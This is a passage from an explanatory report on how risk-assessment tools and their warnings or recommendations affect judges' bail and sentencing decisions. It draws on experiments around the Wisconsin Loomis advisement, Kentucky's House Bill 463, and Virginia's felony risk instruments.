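Other participants were also told how often the machine's predictions were wrong. This made essentially no difference either, even though error rates seem like the natural remedy for cautions as vague as the court's. Judges might use error rates better than laypeople do, but the result gives less reason to expect that disclosing them would help much.

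The researchers also worried that a warning would have little effect on people who had already decided, because people tend to stick to their choices. They therefore ran a version in which participants saw the machine's prediction before making any decision. The court's warnings still did not affect bail decisions. The results also did not change when the researchers included more defendants who had committed violent crimes, whether the machine predicted crime in general or violent crime specifically.

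Only much stronger measures had an effect. When participants learned after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, and earned money for being right, the warnings had a small, weakly significant effect, which chance could fairly easily have produced. When the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, participants followed the advice less often, and the effect passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. However, Max Planck Law's summary reports that participants followed the advice less when it was closer to the truth.

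### Why a general warning can backfire

People who read a general warning learn that the tool makes mistakes, but not which predictions are wrong. They can respond by trusting every prediction a little less, but this only helps if they can tell the bad predictions from the good ones, or if their own judgment is better than the tool's when the two disagree.

The 2019 experiment has the figures to check both conditions. Before seeing the advice, participants were right 60.2 percent of the time, against 68 percent for the program. When two yes-or-no predictions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the program's lead of about 8 points must come entirely from the disagreements. Participants disagreed with the program in about 28 of every 100 answers. Exactly one prediction is right in each disagreement, so the program must have been right in about 18 of them and the participant in about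 10.

Suppose a participant would have accepted the program's prediction in all 28 disagreements, but a warning persuades them to reject a random half of them. They would lose nine correct answers and avoid five wrong ones. The warning is true, since the program makes many mistakes, but the participant makes more mistakes than the program.

Participants who could recognize the program's ten or so mistakes would have gained by rejecting those predictions, but they showed little sign of this skill when they revised their answers. Their accuracy rose by 1.4 points, to 61.6 percent. It would have risen by about the same amount if they had switched toward and away from the program at the same rates but picked which answers to change at random. They had some sense of which cases were difficult, since they departed from the advice more often when the defendant's COMPAS score was near the middle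 of the scale. In another online experiment with risk assessments, participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy, and those who were more confident tended to perform worse.

Random rejection explains how a warning can lower accuracy, but not why Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants rejected the better advice in particular. The warning may have made them wary of predictions that looked surprising. A statistical tool is most useful when the obvious impression of a defendant is wrong, and its predictions look most surprising in those cases. For instance, a 45-year-old with a long record may look more dangerous than a 19-year-old with a short one, while a tool that gives more weight to age may rate the 19-year-old as the higher risk. The experiment did not establish that this was why participants rejected the better advice.

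Warnings may work better when people know what kind of mistake to look for. In three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*) found that warning people about an AI system's biases and errors reduced how much of its bias they took on. A biased system repeats the same kind of mistake, so someone who knows about the bias is more likely to spot the affected cases. The *Loomis* caution about race describes a possible bias of this kind, but judges are not allowed to correct for it based on a defendant's race.

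A court could withhold risk scores that are unlikely to help the judge, instead of attaching a warning to every score. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed a system that tries to give advice only when it will probably improve the person's decision. The software would then sort good advice from bad, but the court would have to decide whether defendants may know about a score that the judge did not see.

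### A disclaimer under a COMPAS score

Another team of researchers tested part of the *Loomis* advisement with real COMPAS scores. They divided 225 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, into three equal groups. Everyone saw profiles of the same 40 Broward County defendants, all Black or white, that listed their race, sex, age, charge and criminal history. The first group saw only the profiles, the second also saw each defendant's COMPAS score, and the third saw the score with a sentence under it based on the court's caution about race. Participants earned $1, plus $2 if they were right more than 65 percent of the time.

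| | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and disclaimer | 53.5% |
| COMPAS alone | 65.0% |

The differences between the three groups of people were small enough to be due to chance. Adding the score did not make people more accurate, even though COMPAS was about 11 points more accurate than people working without it. The disclaimer had no detectable effect on accuracy.

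That is weaker evidence against the disclaimer than it may seem, because a disclaimer could change many answers without changing accuracy if it corrected as many mistakes as it caused. The disclaimer also contained only one of the court's five cautions. Still, when the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the disclaimer. Some said they had ignored the scores, some had relied on them heavily, and others had used them as a starting point or to check their own view.

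The same team then measured how much the score influenced people's own ratings. New participants saw the same 40 defendants, but one group saw each COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. Participants then gave each defendant a risk score. The average was 3.88 in the group that saw lowered scores and 5.96 in the group that saw raised ones. The displayed scores differed by at most six points, so participants' ratings differed by at least a third as much. The researchers' own index of this influence averaged 57 percent across the defendants.

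The first experiment measured the disclaimer's effect on accuracy. The second measured how far people's ratings moved toward the score, but no group saw the disclaimer. The two experiments therefore don't show whether the disclaimer weakens anchoring. Repeating the second experiment with the disclaimer beneath half of the scores would answer the question.

### Deciding before seeing the score

The false scores in that experiment strongly affected people's ratings, while the program's predictions in the 2019 experiment changed only 7.6 percent of answers. One explanation is that people read the false scores along with the profile, before they had formed a view, while the 2019 participants had already committed to an answer when they saw the predictions.

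The two experiments also differed in other ways. One used false scores and asked for a rating from 0 to 10, which can shift by a point or two, while the other used a working program and asked for a yes or no. So comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from deciding first.

Better evidence comes from experiments that vary only whether people make their own prediction before or after seeing the score. Noti and Chen describe an earlier pretrial experiment in which people were most accurate when they predicted first. If predicting first only made people stubborn, they should have lost the benefit of the score's greater accuracy. It may have helped because people who have already worked through a case have something to compare the score with.

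A court could copy this procedure by having the judge write down a tentative decision before seeing the score. Loomis's appeal had no such record. If Judge Horne had written down a tentative sentence before seeing the three bar charts, the appeals court could have compared it with the one he imposed.

The comparison would still be imperfect, since some people change their minds simply because they get a second chance to think. In the 2019 experiment, 50 answers moved away from the advice, which suggests that this happens. No group answered twice without any advice, so some of the other 340 changes may also have been second thoughts. A judge who knows that an appeals court will see both decisions might also avoid changing the first one, which would reduce the influence of good scores as well as bad ones.

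### From online participants to judges

The obvious objection to these experiments is that none of the participants were judges. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose laypeople deliberately, arguing that differences in judges' experience with risk tools and in local attitudes to jail could distort the results. This is not a strong reason, because randomly assigning judges to groups would spread those differences evenly, as it does for laypeople. But because of those differences, a clear result would take more judges, and judges are hard to recruit.

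The 2019 participants also differed from the general population. About 60 percent had a bachelor's degree, twice the national share, and 54 percent called themselves liberal, compared with 33 percent nationally. Recruiting people with jury experience made the sample only slightly more like judges, since jurors mainly decide guilt and do not set bail.

Professional experience does not necessarily protect people from anchoring. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Sentences averaged five months after a low roll and eight after a high one. Unlike a dice roll, a risk score relates to the defendant, so professionals have more reason to let it affect them.

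Professionals may also use a score better than laypeople do. Portela, Castillo and colleagues had several groups, including one of professionals, predict reoffending and then revise their predictions with a risk assessment instrument. All the groups improved, and the professionals generally performed better. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), apparently an earlier version of the study, describes the task as predicting whether someone released from prison would return within two years for a new crime. The instrument was a machine-learning version of one that a justice department already used. This result is more encouraging than the others, but the study tested the effect of the instrument's advice and did not test the *Loomis* warning.

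Participants also had far less information than a judge. They read a few lines about each defendant, with nothing about family, work or the strength of the evidence, and heard no arguments. This may have made them rely on the score more than a judge would. Or they may have relied on it less, since a judge facing a long and contradictory file might find a single number more attractive.

The absence of lawyers from these experiments limits their findings about the warning more than their findings about the score. In court, a defense lawyer can read the advisement aloud and explain which caution applies to the client. For example, the lawyer could point out that a high violence score came mostly from the client's youth and early first arrest, which a general warning wouldn't tell the judge. Participants in the experiments only read the advisement and heard no such argument, so the warning might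 have more effect in court. It might also have less, because a judge sees the same standard paragraphs in report after report and may stop reading them.

The participants were not responsible for what happened to anyone, whereas judges have to live with their decisions and may face voters. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to imitate higher stakes with money. In one group, participants gained 20 pence for each correct prediction and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. In others, they lost 50 pence for one type of mistake and 10 pence for the opposite type. Each group had 20 people.

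The payments changed how harsh participants were. When missing a future offender cost them more money, they predicted new crimes about 11 percentage points more often, even before they saw the advice. When wrongly predicting a crime cost them more, they predicted new crimes about 7 points less often. But none of these payments made participants more or less likely to change an answer after seeing the advice. The only payment that did was a guaranteed 10 pence for matching the program, whatever happened to the defendant, which roughly doubled the share of answers they changed.

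These results suggest that responsibility would make judges more cautious about release without making them pay more attention to the score. But a judge who expects blame for departing from a recommendation is more like the participants whom the researchers paid to agree. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues regard their immediate cash payments as the upper limit of what real-world incentives could do. This seems too strong, since the risk of losing an election after a released defendant kills someone would be a far stronger incentive for a judge than 50 pence.

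### The missing test on judges

When the Wisconsin court ruled in 2016, ProPublica reported that the effect on sentencing judges was unclear, and it remains unclear. No published experiment appears to have tested the warning on sitting judges, or compared decisions based on real presentence reports with and without it.

Researchers could compare Wisconsin sentences from before and after July 2016. If the warning weakened the influence of COMPAS, the gap between the sentences of high-scoring and low-scoring defendants with similar crimes and records should have narrowed relative to the gap in states that used similar scores without a warning. But the court also limited how judges could use the scores in the same decision. A narrower gap could therefore mean that judges took the warning seriously, or that they were obeying the rule against using scores to set the severity of a sentence.

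A randomized trial could separate the two. Wisconsin cannot leave the required advisement out of some reports, but it could add error rates or an explanation of the defendant's score to a random half of the reports. Every judge would work under the same legal limits, so any difference in sentences beyond chance would come from the added information.

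## Kentucky: adding a recommendation to the score

Kentucky judges had been hearing defendants' risk levels for years when House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011. The legislature kept the checklist and the levels, and added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Courts often adopt a score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed judges' decisions. Because Kentucky added the recommendation later, researchers could study its effect separately, using judges' actual decisions.

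### The bail call

Kentucky judges usually decide bail by telephone, because people in parts of the state live too far apart for in-person hearings. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has yet reviewed the charges. In 2019 Albright listened to eight sample calls on the state's pretrial website. The calls covered the defendant's name and age, risk score information, the charges, and a description of the incident that quoted the police report.

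Before House Bill 463, officers could leave the risk level out of the call. Afterward, judges had to consider it, and a judge who overrode the new recommendation had to give the officer a reason, though a few words were enough. The law set no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

After the call, if a defendant had not paid within 24 hours, the officer told the court, and the judge could change the bail. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who lacked the money could not pay an agent to post bail for them.

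### The checklist

The table shows the points on the checklist and how they apply to a hypothetical man arrested for shoplifting while he had another case pending. He has lived at a verified address for years but has no verified income. He has a misdemeanor conviction and has missed court twice, once in a misdemeanor case and once over a traffic offense.

| Risk factor | Points | This defendant |
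|---|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past year | 2 | 0 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 |
| Another case pending | 7 | 7 |
| Failure to appear in a felony or misdemeanor case | 2 | 2 |
| Failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation | 1 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | 2 | 2 |
| Felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Violent crime conviction | 1 | 0 |
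| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 0 |
| Conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 13 |

At 13 points, this man is at the top of the moderate band, so the judge hears a recommendation to release him without money bail. One old felony conviction would bring him to 14, and the judge would then hear "high risk" and no recommendation.

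Two of the points could depend on who happened to answer the phone, because an officer counted an address as verified only if at least five people, reached through the defendant's cell phone, confirmed it.

The weights were also new. Until March 18, 2011, a pending case had added 5 points instead of 7, and a failure to appear in a felony or misdemeanor case had added 4 instead of 2.

### The law's overall effect

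Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, was the first to study the law, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. The increase was larger among defendants whom the checklist rated low or moderate risk.

By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also noticed that judges were overriding the tool's findings.

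The law had a much smaller effect on who stayed in jail. In a policy brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) measured the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who were released before trial by any route, including paying bail. That share rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the recommendation every time. Within a couple of years, the share had fallen below its level before the law.

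Release without money bail could rise much more than release overall because money bail keeps people in jail only if they don't pay it. Many defendants who benefited from the recommendation would probably have paid, or would have had their bail changed after the first 24 hours. They kept their money and perhaps got home sooner, but they would have been released before trial either way.

Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with releases. Some increase was almost unavoidable, since people in jail cannot skip court or commit crimes outside. Whether the law was worthwhile depends on how one weighs that increase against the jail time and money it saved defendants.

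These results reflect the whole law, which ran to about 150 pages and 110 sections and changed policing as well as bail. Stevenson's study therefore cannot show how much of the change came from the recommendation.

### Defendants with and without a recommendation

To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright examined the first bail decision in about 131,000 cases from March 18, 2011, when the new weights took effect, to June 30, 2013, just before Kentucky replaced the checklist with the PSA. The checklist therefore defined each risk level the same way throughout the period.

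The checklist rated 90 percent of these cases low or moderate. Before the law, judges granted release without money bail in only 32 percent of cases. The legislature was asking for far more leniency than judges had been showing, so the recommendation could change many decisions, but judges could also override it in many cases.

Albright's first method uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group, because the law recommended nothing for them. If Kentucky's judges had become more lenient toward everyone in the middle of 2011, high-risk defendants should have benefited too, but they did not. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about 50 percent from the starting level of 31 percent. (Her regression table gives a slightly larger sample, 142,466 cases, and an effect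 of 16 points.) The result was nearly the same whether or not she controlled for the charge, judge, county and defendant's characteristics.

This method assumes that without the law the two groups would have kept moving in parallel. Albright found no sign that they had been drifting apart before June 2011. But she had less than three months of earlier data, too short a period to rule out a slow drift.

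The effect appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Before the law, defendants with a score of 0 were released without money bail 60 percent of the time, and the law raised that rate by 14.8 percentage points. For defendants with a score of 13, the rate had been 18 percent, and the law raised it by 10.1 percentage points, a smaller increase but a larger one relative to the earlier rate.

### The cutoff between 13 and 14

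Albright studied defendants near the cutoff using a version of regression discontinuity that compares the jump at the cutoff before and after the law.

After the law took effect, defendants just below the 14-point cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it, who were released that way 16 percent of the time. The recommendation explains only part of that gap, because two other things change at the cutoff. The judge hears "high" instead of "moderate," and about 60 percent of defendants just above the cutoff have a felony conviction, compared with 40 percent just below.

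Those two differences already existed before June 2011, when neither group had a recommendation and the gap at the cutoff was 6.5 points. Subtracting that from 12.7 leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation, an increase of about 40 percent over the 16 percent baseline. The estimate of the earlier gap is imprecise because it is based on so few months of data, but the 6.2-point difference is statistically significant.

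### The new duty to consider the score

Both calculations treat the recommendation as the only relevant change in June 2011. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may not have done before. Some of the 50 percent increase may therefore have come from those judges learning that a defendant was low or moderate risk. If learning the level made them more lenient toward these defendants, which is likely for "low" but less certain for "moderate," then 50 percent is an upper bound on the effect of the recommendation.

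To estimate how often judges had used the risk levels before the law, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff between 5 and 6 points, where the level changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. After the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 9.9 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was 7.9 percentage points. If the level affects all judges who use it by the same amount, they must have been using it in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9 = 0.8).

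She then applied that figure to the cutoff at 14. In the remaining 20 percent of cases, the label was new in June 2011, so its effect is mixed into the 6.2 points. If L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high," in percentage points, then:

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

Albright could not measure L directly, but she could estimate its range. Before the law, the gap at this cutoff was 6.5 points, which combined 80 percent of L with the effect of the felony convictions. Neither a high-risk label nor a felony conviction should make a judge more lenient, so 0.8 × L is at most 6.5, and L is between 0 and 8.1. The effect of the recommendation is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40 percent of the baseline. The abstract of her November 2024 version had given a single figure of 40 percent.

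The lower end of this range depends heavily on the 80 percent figure, which is an estimate based on a 2-point difference that was not statistically significant. Before the law, judges may have used the levels in almost all cases, or in well under 80 percent of them. If they used them in only half of cases, L could be as high as 13, and the same calculation would put the lower limit at about zero.

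The figure of 30 to 40 percent applies to defendants near the cutoff, so it is not a corrected version of the 50 percent. It is also much smaller in percentage points, about 5 or 6 compared with 15. Albright could not make the same correction for all low- and moderate-risk defendants because she would have needed to know how judges respond to hearing a risk level compared with hearing none, and Kentucky's records do not show which calls included a risk level.

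### Defendants who were obviously low risk

Albright dealt with this problem by looking at defendants for whom the label gave the judge almost no new information. She selected people with a misdemeanor charge and a score of 0, who made up 7 percent of cases. They had no convictions, no pending cases and no missed court dates, so a judge who heard those facts could already see that they were low risk.

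After the law, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66 percent. The law should have made little difference to this group if judges had changed their decisions only because they were now hearing the risk levels.

This is the paper's best evidence that the recommendation had an effect apart from the score. It does not depend on the 80 percent estimate or on what happens at a cutoff, but it uses the same high-risk comparison group and the same short period before the law, so any error from those would affect this result too.

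Albright points to similar results elsewhere. When Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its own risk assessment, its release rate fell by 50 percent, according to a 2024 study by David Hausman. But the agency changed the predictions at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied criminal cases where someone had miscalculated the sentence that guidelines recommended. These mistakes affected the sentences judges gave, even though the mistakes reflected nothing about the crime or the defendant.

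### Cover for a release that goes wrong

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. In her model, a judge compares the expected cost to himself of each decision. Releasing someone without money bail is costly if the person then misses court or gets arrested. Setting money bail is costly if it leaves the person in jail. The judge sets money bail when:

chance of misconduct × cost of blame > chance of detention × cost of detention

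Suppose money bail would keep half of a group of defendants in jail, and a judge minds being blamed for a bad release five times as much as detaining someone. The judge will set money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10 percent (0.1 × 5 = 0.5 × 1). If a recommendation to release halves the blame, because the judge can say he followed the legislature's advice, he will set money bail only when the chance is above 20 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent risk now goes home without paying, even though the judge's estimate of that risk has not changed.

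Albright found that the recommendation increased leniency for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no change for high-risk defendants. This pattern would be expected if the recommendation reduced the blame judges might face. If it had only told judges the risk level, it should have had no effect on those who already knew it.

Kentucky is one of 29 states that elect their trial judges. Stevenson and Doleac note that judges tend to impose harsher sentences as an election approaches, and suggest that risk scores could in theory give "political cover" to judges who would prefer to be lenient. They also contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where governors appoint judges and the two most recent governors had championed reform. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. But the law also changed much else about bail, so the comparison cannot show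 that judges' job security made the difference.

The direct evidence that judges use recommendations to deflect blame is anecdotal. Albright cites reports of New York City judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But a law that requires release is a much better excuse than a recommendation that a judge can override with a few words.

She also cites a case in Milwaukee, where the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained partly that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The case supports the idea that going against an assessment can increase blame. It fits less well with another part of the model, which assumes that officials who require money bail face no blame if the defendant pays and then offends.

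### A penalty for disagreeing

A theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022), reaches a similar prediction. It assumes that judges face an added penalty for mistakes they make against a recommendation, whereas Albright assumes that following the recommendation reduces the penalty. The added penalty could come from audits or public criticism. It could also be psychological, since people often feel losses more strongly than gains and a judge may measure losses against the recommended decision.

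If a mistake is worse for a judge when it goes against a recommendation, the recommendation changes how much risk the judge will accept. Suppose that a judge considers one bad release as bad as four needless detentions, and that going against the recommendation makes either mistake worse by the equivalent of one needless detention.

| Recommendation | Judge releases if the risk is at most |
|---|---|
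| None | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20% |
| Release | (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1 + 4) = 33% |
| Detain | 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 1) = 17% |

If the judge puts a defendant's risk at 25 percent, he will detain the defendant when there is no recommendation and release him when the recommendation is release. The judge's estimate may already include all the information the algorithm could provide, as well as information it lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. The recommendation still changes the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess regard this as a loss, because the judge acts less on what only he knows.

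Albright's version fits Kentucky better, because the state recommended only release. Under the penalty theory, a Kentucky judge who set money bail against the recommendation would face an extra penalty only if the defendant would have behaved well after release. Nobody can know that about a jailed defendant, so the penalty would have to come from the judge's own conscience or from someone reviewing his overrides. Under Albright's version, the recommendation would give the judge cover when a defendant he released misbehaves, which is a mistake that voters and reporters do see.

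The theories also differ on whether the influence is harmful. McLaughlin and Spiess assume the judge already weighs the two errors as society would, so any push from the recommendation makes decisions worse. If elected judges instead fear bad releases too much, as Stevenson and Doleac argue, a push toward release could correct for that fear. Legislators who think judges set money bail too often would then see the influence as the purpose of the law.

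McLaughlin and Spiess propose that designers issue recommendations less often if judges find them hard to override, and that an algorithm output "don't know," or withhold its risk score, when it is least certain. Kentucky gave no recommendation for anyone rated high risk, whereas their model would withhold recommendations for borderline defendants, where the judge's own information is most useful. The proposal comes from a mathematical model and has not been tested in court.

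### Other explanations for the change

House Bill 463 told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. That could have changed which defendants reached the bail call and made judges look more or less lenient than they were. Albright therefore removed the affected offenses from her data, using a list of charges from Louisville police procedures. Another part of the law could still have affected only low- and moderate-risk defendants, but she looked for one and interviewed practitioners, and identified only the change in policing.

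The recommendation may have changed judges' estimates of risk, and this is harder to rule out. A level ranks defendants but doesn't give a probability. A judge who took "moderate" to mean a 40 percent risk might have concluded from the legislature's advice that the true figure was lower. Albright's model excludes this possibility by assuming that the recommendation tells judges nothing about risk beyond the level. Her results for the obviously low-risk group make a change in estimates less likely to be the full explanation, but judges had been setting money bail for a third of those defendants, so they may have overestimated the risk there too.

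Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it was easier. Before the law, they could set money bail without giving a reason. Afterward, they had to give one for nine defendants in ten. Doing so took little effort, but a judge with no strong view may still have avoided it. Other judges may have deferred to the recommendation because they thought elected legislators were entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear.

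Kentucky's data cannot separate these motives from fear of blame. In every case the recommendation would still be influencing judges, so the uncertainty affects Albright's explanation but not her estimates. Her wording has varied. In the November 2024 abstract, she wrote that recommendations gave judges "reputational cover." In the abstract on the website of the Minneapolis Fed, where she works as an economist, she says only that they change "the cost of certain decisions," which could include the trouble of giving a reason.

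The blame theory does not easily explain why the effect faded, as Stevenson found. If the recommendation protected judges from blame in 2011, it should have kept protecting them as long as it was in place. Judges may have learned that the public blamed them anyway, or they may have followed the new law closely at first and then gradually returned to old habits. The change of instrument in July 2013 may also have contributed. Albright's data end just before that change, so her estimates cover the law's first two years and may overstate its effect in later ones.

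Researchers could test the blame theory by comparing judges who will soon face an election with judges who have years left in office. If the recommendation influences judges because it protects them from blame, it should have a larger effect on those closer to an election.

### Frequent overrides and a large effect

Stevenson and Doleac calculated that the median Kentucky judge released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. They concluded from this and the small change in detention that the reform had little effect. Albright studied the same law and concluded that its recommendation had a large effect.

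The two conclusions are compatible because they compare the law's effect with different baselines. Of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants in Albright's data, about 31 would have been released without money bail if the law had not passed, and about 46 were released that way after it did. Judges still overrode the recommendation in the other 54 cases. The increase of 15 is disappointing compared with the 69 releases that full compliance would have added, but it raised the number of defendants released without money bail by about half.

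Override rates can mislead about individual judges in the same way. Stevenson and Doleac found that some judges released more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. But a judge's override rate mainly shows how lenient the judge is. A judge at 70 percent may have been at 70 percent before the law, while a judge at 10 percent may have started at zero. To find out whether the recommendation changed a judge's decisions, researchers would need to know how often that judge released such defendants without money bail before June 2011.

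## Virginia: risk scores in felony sentencing

Kentucky's recommendation applied to people awaiting trial. Virginia gives judges risk assessments when they sentence people for felonies. These judges may be choosing between probation and years in prison, and predicting crime is only one of their aims. The recommendations changed sentences in Virginia too, but neither incarceration nor reoffending fell.

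### Two instruments with opposite purposes

Virginia abolished parole in 1994, lengthened sentences for violent crimes and required people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85 percent of their terms. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains that legislators adopted risk assessment to avert a fiscal "collapse" of the prison system. They wanted to keep 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison to make room for violent ones. They asked the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to design an instrument that would identify the people to divert.

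The commission tried a first version in six judicial circuits and launched a revised one statewide on July 1, 2002. Stevenson and Doleac describe the revised version in the 2019 working paper version of their study. The commission developed the score from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders. It predicts whether a person will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community, and its points depend on the offense, sex, age, employment, marital status and criminal record. To meet the legislature's target, the commission set the cutoff so that the lowest-scoring 25 percent would count as low risk.

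The instrument covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It recommends diversion for those who score below the cutoff. Diversion means probation or another sentence outside jail. For people whose guidelines recommend prison, it can also mean a shorter term in jail, which in Virginia is up to 12 months.

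The other instrument, in use since July 2001, applies to people convicted of rape or sexual assault. The commission built it from the records of 579 offenders to predict a new arrest for a sex offense or another crime against a person within five years. A score that reaches one of its three cutoffs raises the upper limit of the guidelines range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, depending on the cutoff. The upper limit of a 5-to-10-year range, for example, would rise to 15, 20 or 40 years. Virginia designed this instrument to set the severity of a sentence, a use of COMPAS scores that *Loomis* forbids to Wisconsin judges.

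### What the judge sees

Virginia's sentencing guidelines are voluntary and recommend a range based largely on past sentences in similar cases. After a conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor fills out worksheets that produce both the range and the risk score, and the judge receives them before sentencing.

The range appears prominently on the cover sheet. The form for nonviolent offenders has a checkbox beneath the range labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment," which the officer or prosecutor checks if the defendant is low-risk. The sex offense form has three boxes, one for each possible increase in the range's upper limit. A judge who wants the exact score has to look for it in the worksheets. Neither form gives the probability that the defendant will reoffend.

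A judge who goes outside the guidelines must give a written reason. According to *Discretionary Sentencing Guidelines*, a chapter written for lawyers, a judge's failure to give one is not grounds for a defendant to appeal.

Checking the box adds diversion as an option within the guidelines and leaves the original range available. If the range is 13 to 18 months and the box is checked, a judge can choose probation or 15 months in prison without explaining either. Virginia judges can therefore override the recommendation to divert without giving a reason, whereas Kentucky required a brief explanation. If the box is unchecked, probation counts as a departure and the judge must give a written reason, as was true before the instrument existed.

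This also makes official compliance figures less informative, because a judge could send every low-risk defendant to prison and still have a perfect compliance record. Judges have followed the guidelines in about 80 percent of cases since 2000, and since 2009 legislators have formally considered compliance when deciding whether to reappoint a judge.

### The jump at the low-risk cutoff

Stevenson and Doleac measured the recommendation's influence by comparing nonviolent offenders just below the low-risk cutoff with those just above it. They used the commission's sentencing records from July 2002 to June 2004, the first two years of statewide use. In the working paper, offenders just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer.

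The *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to the published article reports a nearly identical percentage for sentence length, based on 9,404 defendants. The difference was 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The published estimate is less precise than the one in the working paper, with a margin of error that runs from about five days to more than three months.

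The comparison would be misleading if officials adjusted the scores of defendants they wanted to help or punish. Stevenson and Doleac checked for sudden differences at the cutoff in age, sex, race, offense, recent convictions and recommended sentence, and found none.

Defendants just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same scores, so the jump mainly measures the effect of the checked box. A judge who ignored the box and read the exact scores would have had little reason to treat these defendants differently.

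Farther from the cutoff, the researchers had to estimate risk because people sentenced before July 2002 had no scores. They predicted each person's score from information such as age, offense and criminal record. In the published appendix, the link between predicted risk and months of incarceration became about a quarter stronger after Virginia introduced the instrument. The working paper estimated that sentences rose by about 10 percent for the riskiest fifth of defendants and fell by about 7 percent for the least risky fifth.

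Some of this influence probably came through prosecutors. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia result from guilty pleas, and many plea agreements specify the sentence, which the judge then approves or rejects. The risk assessment can be available during negotiations, so a prosecutor may offer a better deal to a defendant with a checked box. About 30 percent of the defendants who appeared eligible had no risk assessment. Some may not have been eligible, but commission staff said officials were more likely to skip the form when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence.

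### No detectable gain in safety or fall in incarceration

The jump at the cutoff shows that the recommendation made a difference, but not whether it put fewer nonviolent offenders behind bars, as the legislature wanted. To find out, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible felony defendants in the two years before and the two years after July 2002, a total of 64,675 cases. They left out the circuits that had tried the earlier version.

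The table shows the change for eligible defendants relative to ineligible ones, as reported in the published appendix. The last column gives the 95 percent margin of error, calculated from the appendix's standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going to jail or prison | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | −0.4% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |

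All three increases are small enough to be due to chance. More importantly, the margins of error leave little room for the hoped-for benefits. Even at the most favorable end, incarceration fell by less than one percentage point. Sentence length did not fall, as it would have if many people had gone to jail for a few months instead of to prison.

The result for reoffending fell far short of what some researchers had expected from prediction tools. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that letting an algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24 percent without jailing more people. In Virginia, about 12 percent of eligible defendants had a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing, so a similar reduction would have been almost 3 percentage points. Sentencing differs from bail, but the Virginia data rule out an improvement close to that size.

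Stevenson and Doleac's results on reoffending differ between their 2019 working paper and the published article. In the working paper, they reported a statistically significant increase of about one percentage point in new convictions within three years, and weak signs that new felony charges fell over five to seven years. The fall in charges does not appear in the published appendix. The increase in convictions is not significant in the appendix's main comparison, which covers four years of sentences, but it is significant, at about one percentage point, when the comparison covers six or eight years. The share of people convicted of a new felony within three years of release also rose by a statistically significant 1.6 percentage points. These results are some evidence that reoffending increased slightly, though the appendix includes many tests and a few could be significant by chance. In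 the published abstract, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that risk assessment brought no "detectable gains" in public safety or reduced incarceration.

### Why the total did not change

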